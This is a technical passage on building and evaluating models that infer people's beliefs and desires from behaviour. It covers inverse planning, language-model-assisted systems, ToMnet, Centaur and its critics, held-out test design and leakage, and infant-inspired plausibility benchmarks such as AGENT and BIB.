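A wrong planner can distort both the inferred belief and the inferred desire at once. Suppose forty newcomers to the street all want bread and believe the café is open. They are short-sighted and give the reward at the end of the walk only half its weight. The café's net value to them is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the bakery's is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so twenty go to each shop.

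The developer assumes that the newcomers share one desire and one belief, and that they give payoffs their full weight. Then people who want bread and believe the café is open should choose the bakery 73% of the time. People who want coffee and believe the café is shut should choose it 50% of the time, which fits the newcomers' even split better. With the priors from the table, the calculation gives "wants coffee, believes shut" a probability of 0.97. The inferred desire and belief are both wrong, even though the model predicts the newcomers' choices perfectly.

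The mistake becomes clear when somebody tells the newcomers that the café is open. The calculation predicts that only 5% of newcomers will now go to the bakery, but half of all newcomers still do.

Developers can add the short-sighted planner to the list of candidates, as Steinhardt and Evans did for the procrastinating Alice. The list then includes the right explanation, but both explanations predict an even split, so developers still need the informed newcomers to tell them apart.

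Other planners fail because they search too little. Someone who thinks only a few steps ahead may walk into a dead end and turn back. A model that assumes perfect planning must treat the dead end as noise or as evidence of a different goal, while a model of limited planning can treat it as a mistake on the way to the same goal. In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published an inverse-planning method for such "boundedly rational" agents. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to infer beliefs, rewards and costs as well as goals. Because the extended method doesn't assume that costs are known, it can infer, for example, that purple ground is hard to cross if an astronaut takes a long way around it.

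### Language models as authors of the agent model

Baker and colleagues wrote the map, the payoffs and the list of possible beliefs by hand. Several systems from 2025 use a language model for part of this work, and they differ in how much of the calculation they do in ordinary code.

LIRAS, built by Ying and colleagues, leaves the most to a language model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can process images, reads the instructions and pictures and writes a formal description of the environment and of what the agent may believe, want and see. A separate program then plans and applies Bayes' rule to infer the agent's beliefs and desires. On the food-truck scenes, these inferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. The hand-written model reached 0.78 and 0.91 on nearly the same set. OpenAI's o3, answering the questions directly, reached 0.52 and 0.45.

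Ying and colleagues also ran a version in which Gemini wrote the same formal description but then estimated the answers itself. The correlations fell to 0.03 for beliefs and 0.19 for desires, because the language model could not carry out the inference even from a correct description.

They then changed the rules of a maze game in which a player collects keys to reach one of four gems. In one example, the player took the same path under both rules. When a key opened only one door, people thought gem B was the most likely goal. When keys were reusable, they rated gems A and B about equally, and LIRAS made the same shift while the other models did not. Across all the maze tasks, LIRAS's ratings correlated with people's at 0.74 to 0.79, about as well as one half of the participants' ratings correlated with the other half's. The o3 model did slightly better on two of the five tasks but dropped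 to 0.52 when keys were reusable.

LIRAS works only in grid worlds and needs a full list of the possible actions. It also requests new descriptions until one runs without errors. This catches broken code, but a description with the wrong walking cost would also run.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have a language model propose hypotheses and estimate how likely each action is under each one. Code then computes the posterior. In their test, an agent walks far enough to see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at a Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. If it is open, the same walk suggests no clear preference. With GPT-4o as the language model, the system assigned the ranking of Japanese first and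 Chinese second a probability of 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed and 0.3% when it was open. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1.2% and 1.9%, so its answer hardly depended on whether the restaurant was open.

The 48.4% may understate how well the system interpreted the walk. Bayes' rule requires mutually exclusive hypotheses, but GPT-4o wrote the twenty in this list as ordinary sentences, which can overlap in meaning. One was that the agent would choose between Chinese and Japanese food depending on its plans after lunch. Such a hypothesis can take probability from another that describes much the same agent.

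*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets the language model choose which variables to include. The system starts with a minimal model and the latest moment in the story. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds earlier moments or more variables, such as a goal, and recalculates. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her noticing, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. Using only the state of the roses and what she might have observed, the system calculated a probability of 0.50 that she believed they were fresh. After it added her goal and action, the probability rose to 0.97.

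AutoToM averaged 80.9% accuracy on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, against 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses. Models with variables researchers specified by hand reached 82.7%, so choosing the variables automatically lowered accuracy only slightly. But AutoToM chooses variables that make its answer more certain, with a small penalty for each extra variable, so it could choose one that makes it confident in a wrong answer. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, its settings lead it to accept any answer with a probability above about 0.67.

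In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) concentrate on P(action | belief, goal), the part that a planner normally supplies. They compare two explanations by adding up, over the steps of a recording, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that each gives to the action and to the change in belief. A language model estimates the action probabilities. Training a very large model for this is expensive, so they train a small one on simulated household activities and use it to correct the large one:

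corrected probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model).

The ratio shows only what the training changed. On 600 questions about people searching for objects in a simulated home, a model with 405 billion parameters scored 81.3% with the correction and 69.4% without it. The best earlier system scored 76.7%, and people scored 93.0%. Most of the large model's improvement on questions about goals came from one of four question types, where accuracy rose from 21% to about 76%. The system still scored about 80% in five settings absent from the small model's training, including a medieval castle and outer space.

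The language models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps do not show how well current models would do unaided. The results are more useful as evidence about whether to do the calculation inside the language model or in a separate program. When a language model supplies the action probabilities, its errors about people carry over into the expected answers. If a developer uses such a system to check a related language model, the two may agree because they make the same mistakes.

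### Missing candidates and the cost of planning

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed candidates, so an explanation missing from the list always has zero probability. Leaving out an action also distorts the answers. The café table did not include going home as an option. If the walker can go home, and doing so is worth 0, a coffee drinker who believes the café is shut will often go home and will reach the bakery only 21% of the time. Observing a walk to the bakery then raises the probability of "believes shut" to only 0.16, compared with 0.21 in the original table.

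The final probabilities always add up to 1, so they do not reveal such omissions. The developer can detect them by checking the sum before the division. If this sum is much lower for real walks than for walks simulated from the model, the model is missing something that affects how people behave, which may be a candidate belief or desire, an action, or a kind of planner. Zhang and colleagues report the corresponding faults in AutoToM: irrelevant hypotheses, missing variables, and poor probability estimates when several hypotheses are similar.

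Longer lists require much more computation. Three food carts, two of which may be closed, already give 24 possible worlds. On the simulated campus of Doering and colleagues, at most five of the 24 places can be closed, but that still allows 55,455 different sets of beliefs, and a plan must be computed for each set with every candidate desire. Exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, although Baker and colleagues note that approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

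Language models shorten the list by proposing only a few candidates, but running them takes additional computation. AutoToM makes about 30 calls to its language model for each question. When it considers every moment of a story instead of only the relevant ones, it makes about 50 calls and its accuracy falls from 80.9% to 78.0%.

A learned model avoids the search by estimating mental states directly from behaviour. Developers can still do the full calculation for small scenes, such as a street with two shops, and compare the results with the learned model's probabilities. The model may match the calculation on small scenes and still be wrong on a whole campus, but a disagreement on a small scene is easy to trace to a particular prior, payoff or belief.

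## Choosing which people, beliefs and settings to hold out

A learned model may match the calculated probabilities on its training scenes only because it has memorised them. To check, the developer tests the model on data kept out of training. A model that relies on a shortcut fails this test only if the shortcut's cue is missing from the held-out data or points to a wrong answer there, so the choice of what to hold out determines which shortcuts the test can expose.

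### Five kinds of split

Suppose a developer has recordings of many people walking past cafés and bakeries on several streets. The easiest test uses new walks by people who also appear in the training data. A program that has memorised whole walks will fail this test, but one that recognises Ana and has learned that she usually goes to the bakery will do well without inferring anything about her beliefs. If the developer holds out all of Ana's walks, the program can't learn her habits, though it may still do well by using a rule about people in general.

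| New in the test | Shortcut that fails | Shortcut that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes by known people | Recalling a particular walk | Predicting each person's usual destination |
| People | Predicting each person's usual destination | "Most people here go to the bakery" |
| Combinations of beliefs | Storing one answer for each trained combination | "Turning left at the fountain means the café is shut" |
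| Layouts | Relying on the fountain | "People who turn back wanted what they passed" |
| Kinds of task | Relying on rules about shopping trips | "People repeat their last choice" |

When holding out a combination of beliefs, the developer keeps each individual belief in training. For example, if walkers may believe that the café is open or shut and that the bakery is open or shut, the developer can train on three of the four combinations and test on walkers who believe that both are shut. Doering and colleagues similarly hold out belief configurations of their simulated pedestrians.

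Passing one test in the table doesn't guarantee passing another, even one higher up. For example, testing a model with new people on streets from its training data doesn't show whether it can handle new streets. A developer who needs it to handle both new people and new streets has to train it on some people and streets, then test it with different people on different streets.

Failures also become harder to interpret as the held-out cases differ more from the training data. If a program fails on a new walk by a person it was trained on, its training has gone wrong. But a program trained on walks through streets may fail on card games because it lacks information about the game, even though its belief variables may be sound.

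### Leakage

Leakage means that information about the test answers reaches the model during training. A common cause is scenes that appear in both the training and test sets. If a developer cuts long recordings into short clips and divides the clips at random, a test clip may begin where a training clip ended. The model can then match the test clip to a scene from training and reproduce the path that a person in it walked.

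Holding out people isn't enough if several of them walked down the same street on the same morning. They all passed the same "closed" sign, and a model may recognise that morning by the parked cars. The developer should therefore put all recordings from the same street and morning on the same side of the split. Splitting by session has a similar weakness, because someone who took part twice could end up on both sides.

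Splitting a matched pair between training and test can also distort the score. Suppose two copies of a scene differ only in whether a sign is present, and one copy is used in training and the other in the test. A model that recalls the training copy will tend to repeat its answer. This raises the score if the right answer is the same for both copies, and lowers it if the answer reverses. Either way, the score no longer measures how the model uses the sign.

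With large language models, the developer usually can't control or search the text used for pretraining. The story of Sally and Anne has been in print since 1985, so the training data may include many copies with the answer attached. Changing the names and the marble prevents word-for-word recall, but the plot still matches the published story. It is safer to write new items after the model's training cutoff and to keep the answers off the public web.

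A developer can easily check for several of these problems by removing the information needed to answer, for instance by hiding the walk, and running the test again. If the model still beats chance, it is using something else, perhaps a leak or an imbalance in the correct answers.

### New individuals from a familiar population

ToMnet is an early learned mental-state model that its developers tested on new individuals. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained it on simulated agents that move through small mazes and pick up coloured objects. It consists of three neural networks that learn together:

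- The character network turns an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that summarises what is particular to that agent.
- The mental-state network does the same for the current episode so far, taking the agent's character into account.
- The prediction network uses both lists and the current state of the maze to predict the agent's next action, the object it will pick up and the places it will visit.

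In this basic version, nobody labels the agents' desires or beliefs. The networks improve only by reducing their errors in predicting behaviour. Each training example may involve a different agent, so the networks learn to form expectations about an agent from a few episodes.

For one experiment, the researchers trained 120 agents of three kinds: blind agents, agents that could see nearby squares but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. Within each kind, ten agents preferred each of the four objects. The test used another 120 agents, trained the same way from different random starting values. These individuals were new to ToMnet, but it had already observed other agents of every kind and with every preference.

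ToMnet's character network inferred from past episodes which kind of agent it was observing. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored clockwise and one that explored anticlockwise.

A simpler experiment shows how much such a test depends on the population. Rabinowitz and colleagues created agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right or staying put. In some populations each agent nearly always made the same move, and in others the agents were more erratic. ToMnet predicted new agents better when they came from the population it was trained on. Similarly, a program trained on hurried commuters may predict new commuters well but predict tourists poorly.

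### Beliefs missing from the training data

The same researchers adapted the marble story to the mazes. An agent sees its preferred blue object, then must walk to a star before it may collect the object. When it reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places. An agent with a five-by-five field of view notices the swap if the blue object was at most two squares away. Otherwise it heads back to where it saw the object, as Sally does.

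ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including swaps that the agent missed. In tests on 40 new agents, it predicted the general pattern correctly. The agents turned back less often after a swap in view and carried on as before after a distant one. However, ToMnet overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

In the training mazes, objects swapped places on 10% of visits to the star, so ToMnet might have memorised what agents do after swaps. The researchers retrained it without any swaps and found qualitatively identical results. This is stronger evidence than the 40 new agents provide, because the retrained model had not seen the situation that produces false beliefs in training.

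A simple rule, that distant changes don't affect an agent's next move, can still explain much of the result. Agents in these mazes see everything within a square window around them, so they miss only distant changes, and the rule gives nearly the same predictions as reasoning about beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues ruled out a single fixed distance by mixing agents with different fields of view. ToMnet inferred from past behaviour how far each agent could see and adjusted its predictions, but it could have learned a separate distance for each kind of agent. A swap behind an opaque screen next to the agent would distinguish the explanations, because it would be close but unseen.

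A later version of ToMnet also learned to predict the agents' reports of where they thought the objects were, including when those beliefs were false. The simulated agents supplied these reports as training labels, which real people would provide much less reliably. The reports were an extra output from the memory that controlled the agents' actions, and had no effect on those actions themselves. Predicting the reports well therefore does not show that the predicted belief has the right effect on behaviour.

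Later researchers doubted that ToMnet had learned much about minds. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that a replication, ToMnet-N, predicted paths accurately, but attributes this mainly to patterns in its training data, about 10% of which were false-belief scenarios. The training run without swaps is evidence against that explanation for the original network. Another objection concerns the amount of data. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to receive that many. A new maze requires little generalisation when training covers the possible mazes that densely.

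*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks of this type did not generalise on two later benchmarks whose training and test cases come from different distributions. One is AGENT, whose protocol can leave whole types of trial out of training.

Michelson and colleagues' own benchmark varies what the other agent believes. Its rules come from an experiment on chimpanzees. A player and a stronger opponent watch as somebody hides a large and a small treat in two of five boxes and sometimes moves them. A wall may block the opponent's view for part of the time. The opponent then goes to the best treat it knows of and always gets there first, so the player should choose the best treat that the opponent isn't heading for.

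The opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about the location of each treat, which makes nine belief states. Michelson and colleagues generated 47,040 trials from 296 sequences of events. They held out whole belief states rather than dividing the trials at random, which would have put nearly every sequence in both the training and test sets.

A small neural network with no component designed to handle beliefs scored at least 97% on the belief states it had trained on, including when it trained on all nine. The researchers point out that it could have reached this score by memorising rules for each situation. To test this, they trained other copies on all the trials without an opponent and the trials with one type of opponent.

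The most informative copy of the network was trained only on opponents who knew where both treats were. With such an opponent, the smaller treat is always the right choice. The network did badly when the opponent was mistaken or ignorant about the large treat, because the player can often take the large treat safely in those cases. Accuracy was close to perfect on new belief states that called for the same size of treat as the trained ones, and low on the others. A network following the rule "if there is an opponent, take the smaller treat" would produce this pattern.

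Reasoning about beliefs and following the simpler rule were both right every time in this copy's training data, so nothing in training favored reasoning about beliefs. A fairer test trained a network on a mixture of opponents who knew both locations, were wrong about both or knew neither, so that the right choice depended on the opponent's beliefs. This network still struggled with opponents who had no belief about the large treat and a false one about the small treat, as did every other network that had not trained on them. These opponents walk to an empty box or, by accident, to the large treat, so the player has to work out which box they will choose, not just that they are unaware of the large treat.

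Michelson and colleagues trained each network three times from different random starting values. The three copies usually scored within a few percentage points of one another on new belief states. But the standard deviation was 24 points in one case, where the copies had trained on opponents who knew where both treats were and were tested on opponents who were wrong about the small one. With only one copy, the researchers might have reported either success or failure, depending on its starting values.

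### New stories and new tasks

The widest range of held-out tests comes from Centaur, a language model that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built the model by further training Llama 3.1, a general model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a dataset of written transcripts from 160 experiments. The dataset covers more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript includes the instructions, what the participant saw and every choice so far.

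The researchers score each prediction as −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. They average this over all choices, and lower is better. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. Scores in different rows of the table are not comparable because the experiments differ in the number of options.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without further training | Specialised cognitive model |
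|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (10% held out) | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story: flying carpets, not spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Structure: three options to explore, not two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The carpet test shows that the model wasn't relying on a rule tied to the word "spaceship", but the underlying task stayed the same. The structural change was also smaller than it sounds, since Psych-101 includes similar tasks with more than three options. The logic test differed most from the training data, because the researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of it.

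Binz and colleagues tested for contamination by checking whether Llama had memorised the experiments. A model that has memorised a text soon assigns very high probability to the words that follow, and they found no sign of this in any experiment. They applied the test only up to each participant's first choice, though, so it could detect memorised instructions but not memorised choices. It also couldn't show whether Llama had been trained on published articles that discussed the results.

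In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) found that new participants and new experiments test quite different things. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. On new participants, eight closely comparable models scored between 0.509 and 0.537, about as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur. On eighteen new experiments, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033. Testing only on new participants would have made the models seem almost interchangeable.

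They also compared all fourteen with the best model not trained on Psych-101. All fourteen beat it on new participants, but only three did on new experiments, partly because some of the other eleven were much smaller.

Oh and Gobet point out that nobody in Psych-101 or its larger successor, Psych-201, takes part in more than one experiment. Researchers therefore can't use either dataset to test whether something learned about a person in one task helps predict their behavior in another. That test would be especially useful for mental-state models, because a lasting desire should help predict behavior across tasks.

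### Removing the instructions

Several critics doubted that Centaur used the tasks at all. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat the specialised models using only people's earlier choices. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can exploit this without knowing what the choices are about.

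Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when they removed the instructions, and on two when they left only the sequence of choices. When they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

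The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript showed a participant who had not been answering "J" every time. A good predictor should expect that person to go on as before, so obeying the instruction would have made its predictions worse. The specialised models are also a lenient standard, because the researchers fitted one set of parameters to all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each person's earlier choices. Liu and Ding report that Centaur did significantly better with the original transcripts than with any altered version.

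Oh and Gobet repeated the removals with eight of their own models on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the score is the same as for guessing. R averaged 0.84 when the instructions were removed. It fell to −0.12 when the instructions were cut to a bare list of options and vague phrases such as "a shape" replaced what participants saw and the results of their choices. With only past choices, R was −0.26.

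These models depended heavily on the content of the experiment and much less on the instructions. Oh and Gobet note that past choices were enough in the two tasks that Xie and Zhu studied, but not on average. An R below zero partly reflects how unfamiliar the altered transcripts are, since a model that ignored them and guessed would score 0. A model trained on choices alone might do better. The result therefore shows what information these models use, not how much could be learned from past choices.

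Other critics tested how well Centaur simulates behaviour when it has no human choices to follow. Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored two options much as people do. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that on the same task, Centaur's simulated choices did not show the human tendency to explore more when more choices are left. A specialised model also predicted people better than Centaur did on a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data.

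In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), Centaur's developers report testing it on more tasks that it had not trained on, drawn from Psych-201. Centaur predicted people's behavior better than Llama did, with an average effect size of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), an effect usually considered small. This is evidence against the suspicion that the training helps only with familiar tasks, but it does not show what Centaur does with the instructions.

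*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a much smaller rival built by two of Centaur's developers. It has about 450,000 parameters and consists of layers of memory that store prediction errors. On held-out sessions from 62 studies, CORE's average score was 0.44 per choice, against 0.65 for Centaur. CORE had trained on other sessions of the same experiments, so only the people were new to it. Part of the gap arises because Centaur had trained only on the older dataset and was therefore tested on new tasks.

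CORE has no mechanism for planning, and Binz and Schulz say that simulations of it reproduce signs of planning poorly, but it still predicts choices very well. A model can therefore be accurate on new people without representing how beliefs and desires lead to a plan.

Centaur predicts choices and doesn't output beliefs or desires, and none of these tests compares anything inside it with what a participant believed or wanted. Its results bear on mental states only indirectly, by showing how far a predictor can generalise without labelled variables. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity and is therefore a model of behaviour, not of cognition.

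### Counting people instead of episodes

A test with many episodes may still include few people. Suppose a developer tests a model on 480 episodes from 15 people, with 32 episodes each. Some people are easier to predict than others, so episodes from the same person tend to have similar scores. If the correlation between the scores of two episodes by the same person is 0.1, the design effect is

1 + (32 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.1.

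The similarity among episodes multiplies the variance of the average score by 4.1, so the 480 episodes give about as much information as 117 independent ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Treating all 480 episodes as independent would give a margin of less than 4 points.

Recording more episodes from the same people helps very little. With 64 episodes each, the 15 people provide as much information as about 132 independent episodes, and adding more episodes per person can never raise that figure above 150. Thirty people with 32 episodes each, the same total, provide as much as 234.

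The error matters most when a developer compares two models. Suppose the models are equally good, and the differences between their scores have the same correlation of 0.1 within each person. A test at the 5% level that treats all 480 episodes as independent would give a significant result about a third of the time.

To avoid this, the developer averages the difference between the models for each person and tests the 15 averages. The simplest test is to count the people for whom one model does better. If the models were equally good, each person would be like a coin toss, and one model would do better on 12 or more of the 15 people only 3.5% of the time. Eleven out of 15 would not be significant. A t-test on the 15 averages is usually more sensitive because it also uses the size of each difference.

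In the 2024 paper on Centaur, Binz and colleagues calculated error bars over individual responses and reported t = −144 for the improvement over Llama on new participants. Participants in Psych-101 made about 178 choices each. If responses from the same participant had a correlation of 0.1, accounting for it would shrink the t value to about −33. The improvement would still be clear, but a modest advantage in one small experiment could easily disappear.

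The right unit of analysis depends on what the developer wants to generalise to. For a claim about new streets, the developer should average the results within each street and count each street once, so a thousand people on two streets provide only two data points. For a claim about new tasks, each task counts once. The 2026 result for Centaur on new tasks is averaged this way and is less than three standard errors above zero.

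## Plausibility tests on unseen video

Most recorded behaviour is routine, so a model can do well on held-out people without being tested on many cases where a shortcut and the intended meaning lead to different predictions. In a plausibility test, the developer creates such cases. The model receives two versions of a scene that differ in what somebody does, and passes if it gives the less plausible version the higher surprise score.

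The procedure, called violation of expectation, comes from research on infants, who can't answer questions but tend to look longer at events they did not expect. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for machines and modelled its first task on a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward. In that experiment, infants of five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left and not for a bear on the right. After the toys had changed places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, this time for the bear. Infants who had only got used to the direction of the reach would not have looked longer, because the direction had not changed.

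The surprising video in such a pair looks like the earlier ones, while the expected video looks new. A model that measures only how unfamiliar a video looks will therefore rate the expected video as more surprising.

### Scoring a pair

Imagine a square with a bakery on the left and a café on the right. In eight familiarisation videos, a walker crosses to the bakery. The shops then swap sides for two test videos. In the expected one the walker goes right, to the bakery, and in the surprising one the walker goes left, to the café. Over many such pairs, the developer calculates

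pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the surprising video has the higher score / all pairs.

Guessing gives a score of 50%. A score far below that suggests the model has learned a consistent but wrong rule. For example, a model that has learned "this walker goes left" would score close to 0% on pairs like this one.

Pairwise accuracy uses only the order of the two scores, so a model that scores the videos 10.01 and 10.00 passes, as does one that scores them 20 and 1. It also doesn't test whether a model can classify a single video as odd, which software monitoring a real street would have to do.

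The simplest surprise score is prediction error, the distance between what the model predicted and what the video shows. It can be misleading when several outcomes are likely. Suppose the shops are ten metres to either side of the walker, who visits each half the time. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the point midway between them. A walker who stands still then gets a surprise score of 0, and a normal walk to either shop gets 100.

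A model that outputs probabilities can instead score behaviour by how unlikely it is, using −ln P(observed behaviour), the measure Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. Walking to either shop then gets a low score, and standing still gets a much higher one. But the probabilities of successive steps multiply, so a longer walk tends to score higher only because it is longer.

A third kind of score measures how much the video changes what the model had inferred about the person, such as their goal or how efficiently they move. If the probability of "heading for the bakery" falls from 0.9 to 0 during the video, the score is 0.9. Only this kind of score depends directly on a mental-state variable, so a program without one can still compute the other two.

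Developers also have to combine the frame scores into one score for the video. Gandhi and colleagues used the score of the worst-predicted frame because the alternatives they tried, such as the average, consistently gave lower accuracy. *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022*, by Hein and Diepold, reports that a different network did better with the average on most tasks. On one subtask, one rule gave 82% and the other 64%. Picking whichever rule does best on the test pairs inflates the result, so developers should choose the rule using separate pairs.

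### AGENT

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made 3D animations of a cone, cube or sphere that moves among walls, ramps, gaps and target objects. Their four scenarios follow experiments with infants:

- **Goal preferences.** The agent has chosen one of two objects, and should choose it again when the scene changes.
- **Action efficiency.** The agent has gone over or around an obstacle, and should take a more direct path once the obstacle has gone.
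- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent takes a detour, partly hidden behind a screen. When the screen falls, it should reveal an obstacle that explains the detour.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** The agent overcomes a medium obstacle to reach one object, but only an easy obstacle to reach another. When both are present, it should go to the first.

The benchmark has 3,360 trials, of which 1,920 are for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. The test trials form 480 pairs. Training and validation trials show only expected behaviour, so a model can't simply learn what the surprising videos look like.

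Each scenario contains several types of trial to keep a model from passing by using simple cues. If the falling screen always revealed an empty floor in the surprising videos, a model could pass by checking for an empty floor. In one type, the screen therefore reveals an obstacle that doesn't justify the detour, such as a wall with a doorway. In another, the surprising video shows the agent moving straight through a solid wall, so a rule that straighter paths are always better would fail.

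To check the answers, the researchers had 300 people rate a quarter of the test trials for surprise from 0 to 100, with ten people rating each trial. The average rating was higher for the surprising video in every pair. Individual raters were right 91% of the time by the same pairwise measure.

Shu and colleagues then tested two models. The first combines inverse planning with a physics simulator and scores surprise as the expected distance between the planned and observed paths. The second, ToMnet-G, is a version of the learned network ToMnet that can take in obstacles and other objects. In the results below, both models received the true positions and sizes of everything in the scene instead of having to find them in the video.

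| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| ToMnet-G, trained on everything | 84 | 94 | 85 | 82 | 86 |
| ToMnet-G, one trial type left out | 81 | 63 | 70 | 35 | 63 |
| ToMnet-G, one scenario left out | 73 | 76 | 68 | 80 | 74 |
| Inverse planning, trained on everything | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
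| Inverse planning, one trial type left out | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Inverse planning, one scenario left out | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

ToMnet-G scored 86%, but its accuracy varied widely by type of trial. In two types of goal-preference trial, the object that the agent liked less was also harder to reach, and ToMnet-G got every pair right. In the other two types, both objects were equally easy to reach, and it scored 73% and 53%. Similarly, on the trade-off trials it scored 100% when the less-liked object was harder to reach and 63% when it was not. A network that had learned "agents go to whatever is easier to reach" would produce this pattern without inferring any preferences. With an average of 37 pairs per type, scores between about 34% and 66% are compatible with guessing.

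The solid-wall trials show that a control can become a weaker test once similar trials are in the training set. ToMnet-G scored 100% on them after training on every trial type. When the researchers trained it only on the other efficiency trials, it scored 5%, nearly always giving the path through the wall the lower surprise score.

The two rows are not a fair test of whether leaving out a whole scenario does less harm than leaving out one type, as it appears to. For each omitted scenario, the researchers trained a network on the other three. For each omitted type, they trained a separate network on only the remaining types in the same scenario, which in the trade-off scenario meant a single type. The low score of 35% may therefore reflect how little variety that network had seen.

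Neither omission hurt inverse planning much, but it had a built-in planner and physics simulator. It did worst on trials where the agent should jump over a small wall. After training, it sometimes overestimated the relative effort of jumping and predicted that the agent would walk around the wall.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues used simpler pictures and a larger gap between training and test. Plain shapes move around a grid that the viewer sees from above. Each episode has eight familiarisation videos and a test video, and there are six tasks:

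- **Preference.** The objects swap places, as in Woodward's experiment.
- **Multi-agent.** It should be more surprising for a familiar agent to switch objects than for a newcomer to choose that object.
- **Inaccessible goal.** Switching objects should be more surprising if the agent can still reach its favourite.
- **Efficient agent.** An agent that has always taken the shortest route should not make a detour.
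- **Inefficient agent.** A detour should be less surprising from an agent that has made needless detours before.
- **Instrumental action.** An agent that fetched a key to remove a barrier should not fetch it when no barrier is in the way.

In some of the 28,000 training episodes, an agent chooses between two objects right next to it, and in others it travels across the grid to a single object. To pass the preference task, a model has to combine what it learns from both kinds of episode.

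The researchers tested three neural networks based on ToMnet's design. Two predicted the agent's next action and one predicted the next frame. Other researchers later used the same tasks to test infants and two more models. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed videos from all six tasks to 11-month-olds. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used inverse planning.

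| Task | Three networks (%) | Video transformer (%) | Hierarchical Bayesian model (%) | Did infants look reliably longer at the surprising video? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3–48.3 | 82.1 | 99.7 | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 48.2–50.3 | 49.1 | 99.2 | No |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0–81.6 | 89.8 | 99.7 | No |
| Efficient agent | 95.3–99.5 | 98.3 | 95.8 | Yes |
| Inefficient agent | 50.1–73.8 | 29.5 | 96.6 | No |
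| Instrumental action | 67.0–79.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 | No |

On the preference task, two of the three networks scored about 48%. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The third scored 26% because it had learned which location the agent usually went to instead of which object. All three did very well with efficient agents but much worse with inefficient ones, so they had mostly learned that every agent takes a short path.

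The infants' results support the intended answers on only two of the six tasks. Between 47 and 49 infants completed each task in the main experiment. In the multi-agent task, they even tended to look longer at the video that was meant to be expected, though not significantly. That video was the only one with a new character, which may have caught their attention. Stojnić and colleagues suggest other reasons for the null results, such as infants having had no chance to learn how a key worked. The infants may well have the relevant expectations, but the benchmark's answers for these four tasks are based on earlier experiments with different materials.

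The researchers also put the infants' looking times and the networks' surprise scores on a common scale and measured how far apart they were. The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. A model with no expectations, which gave every video a score of 0, would have been closer to the infants, at 0.14.

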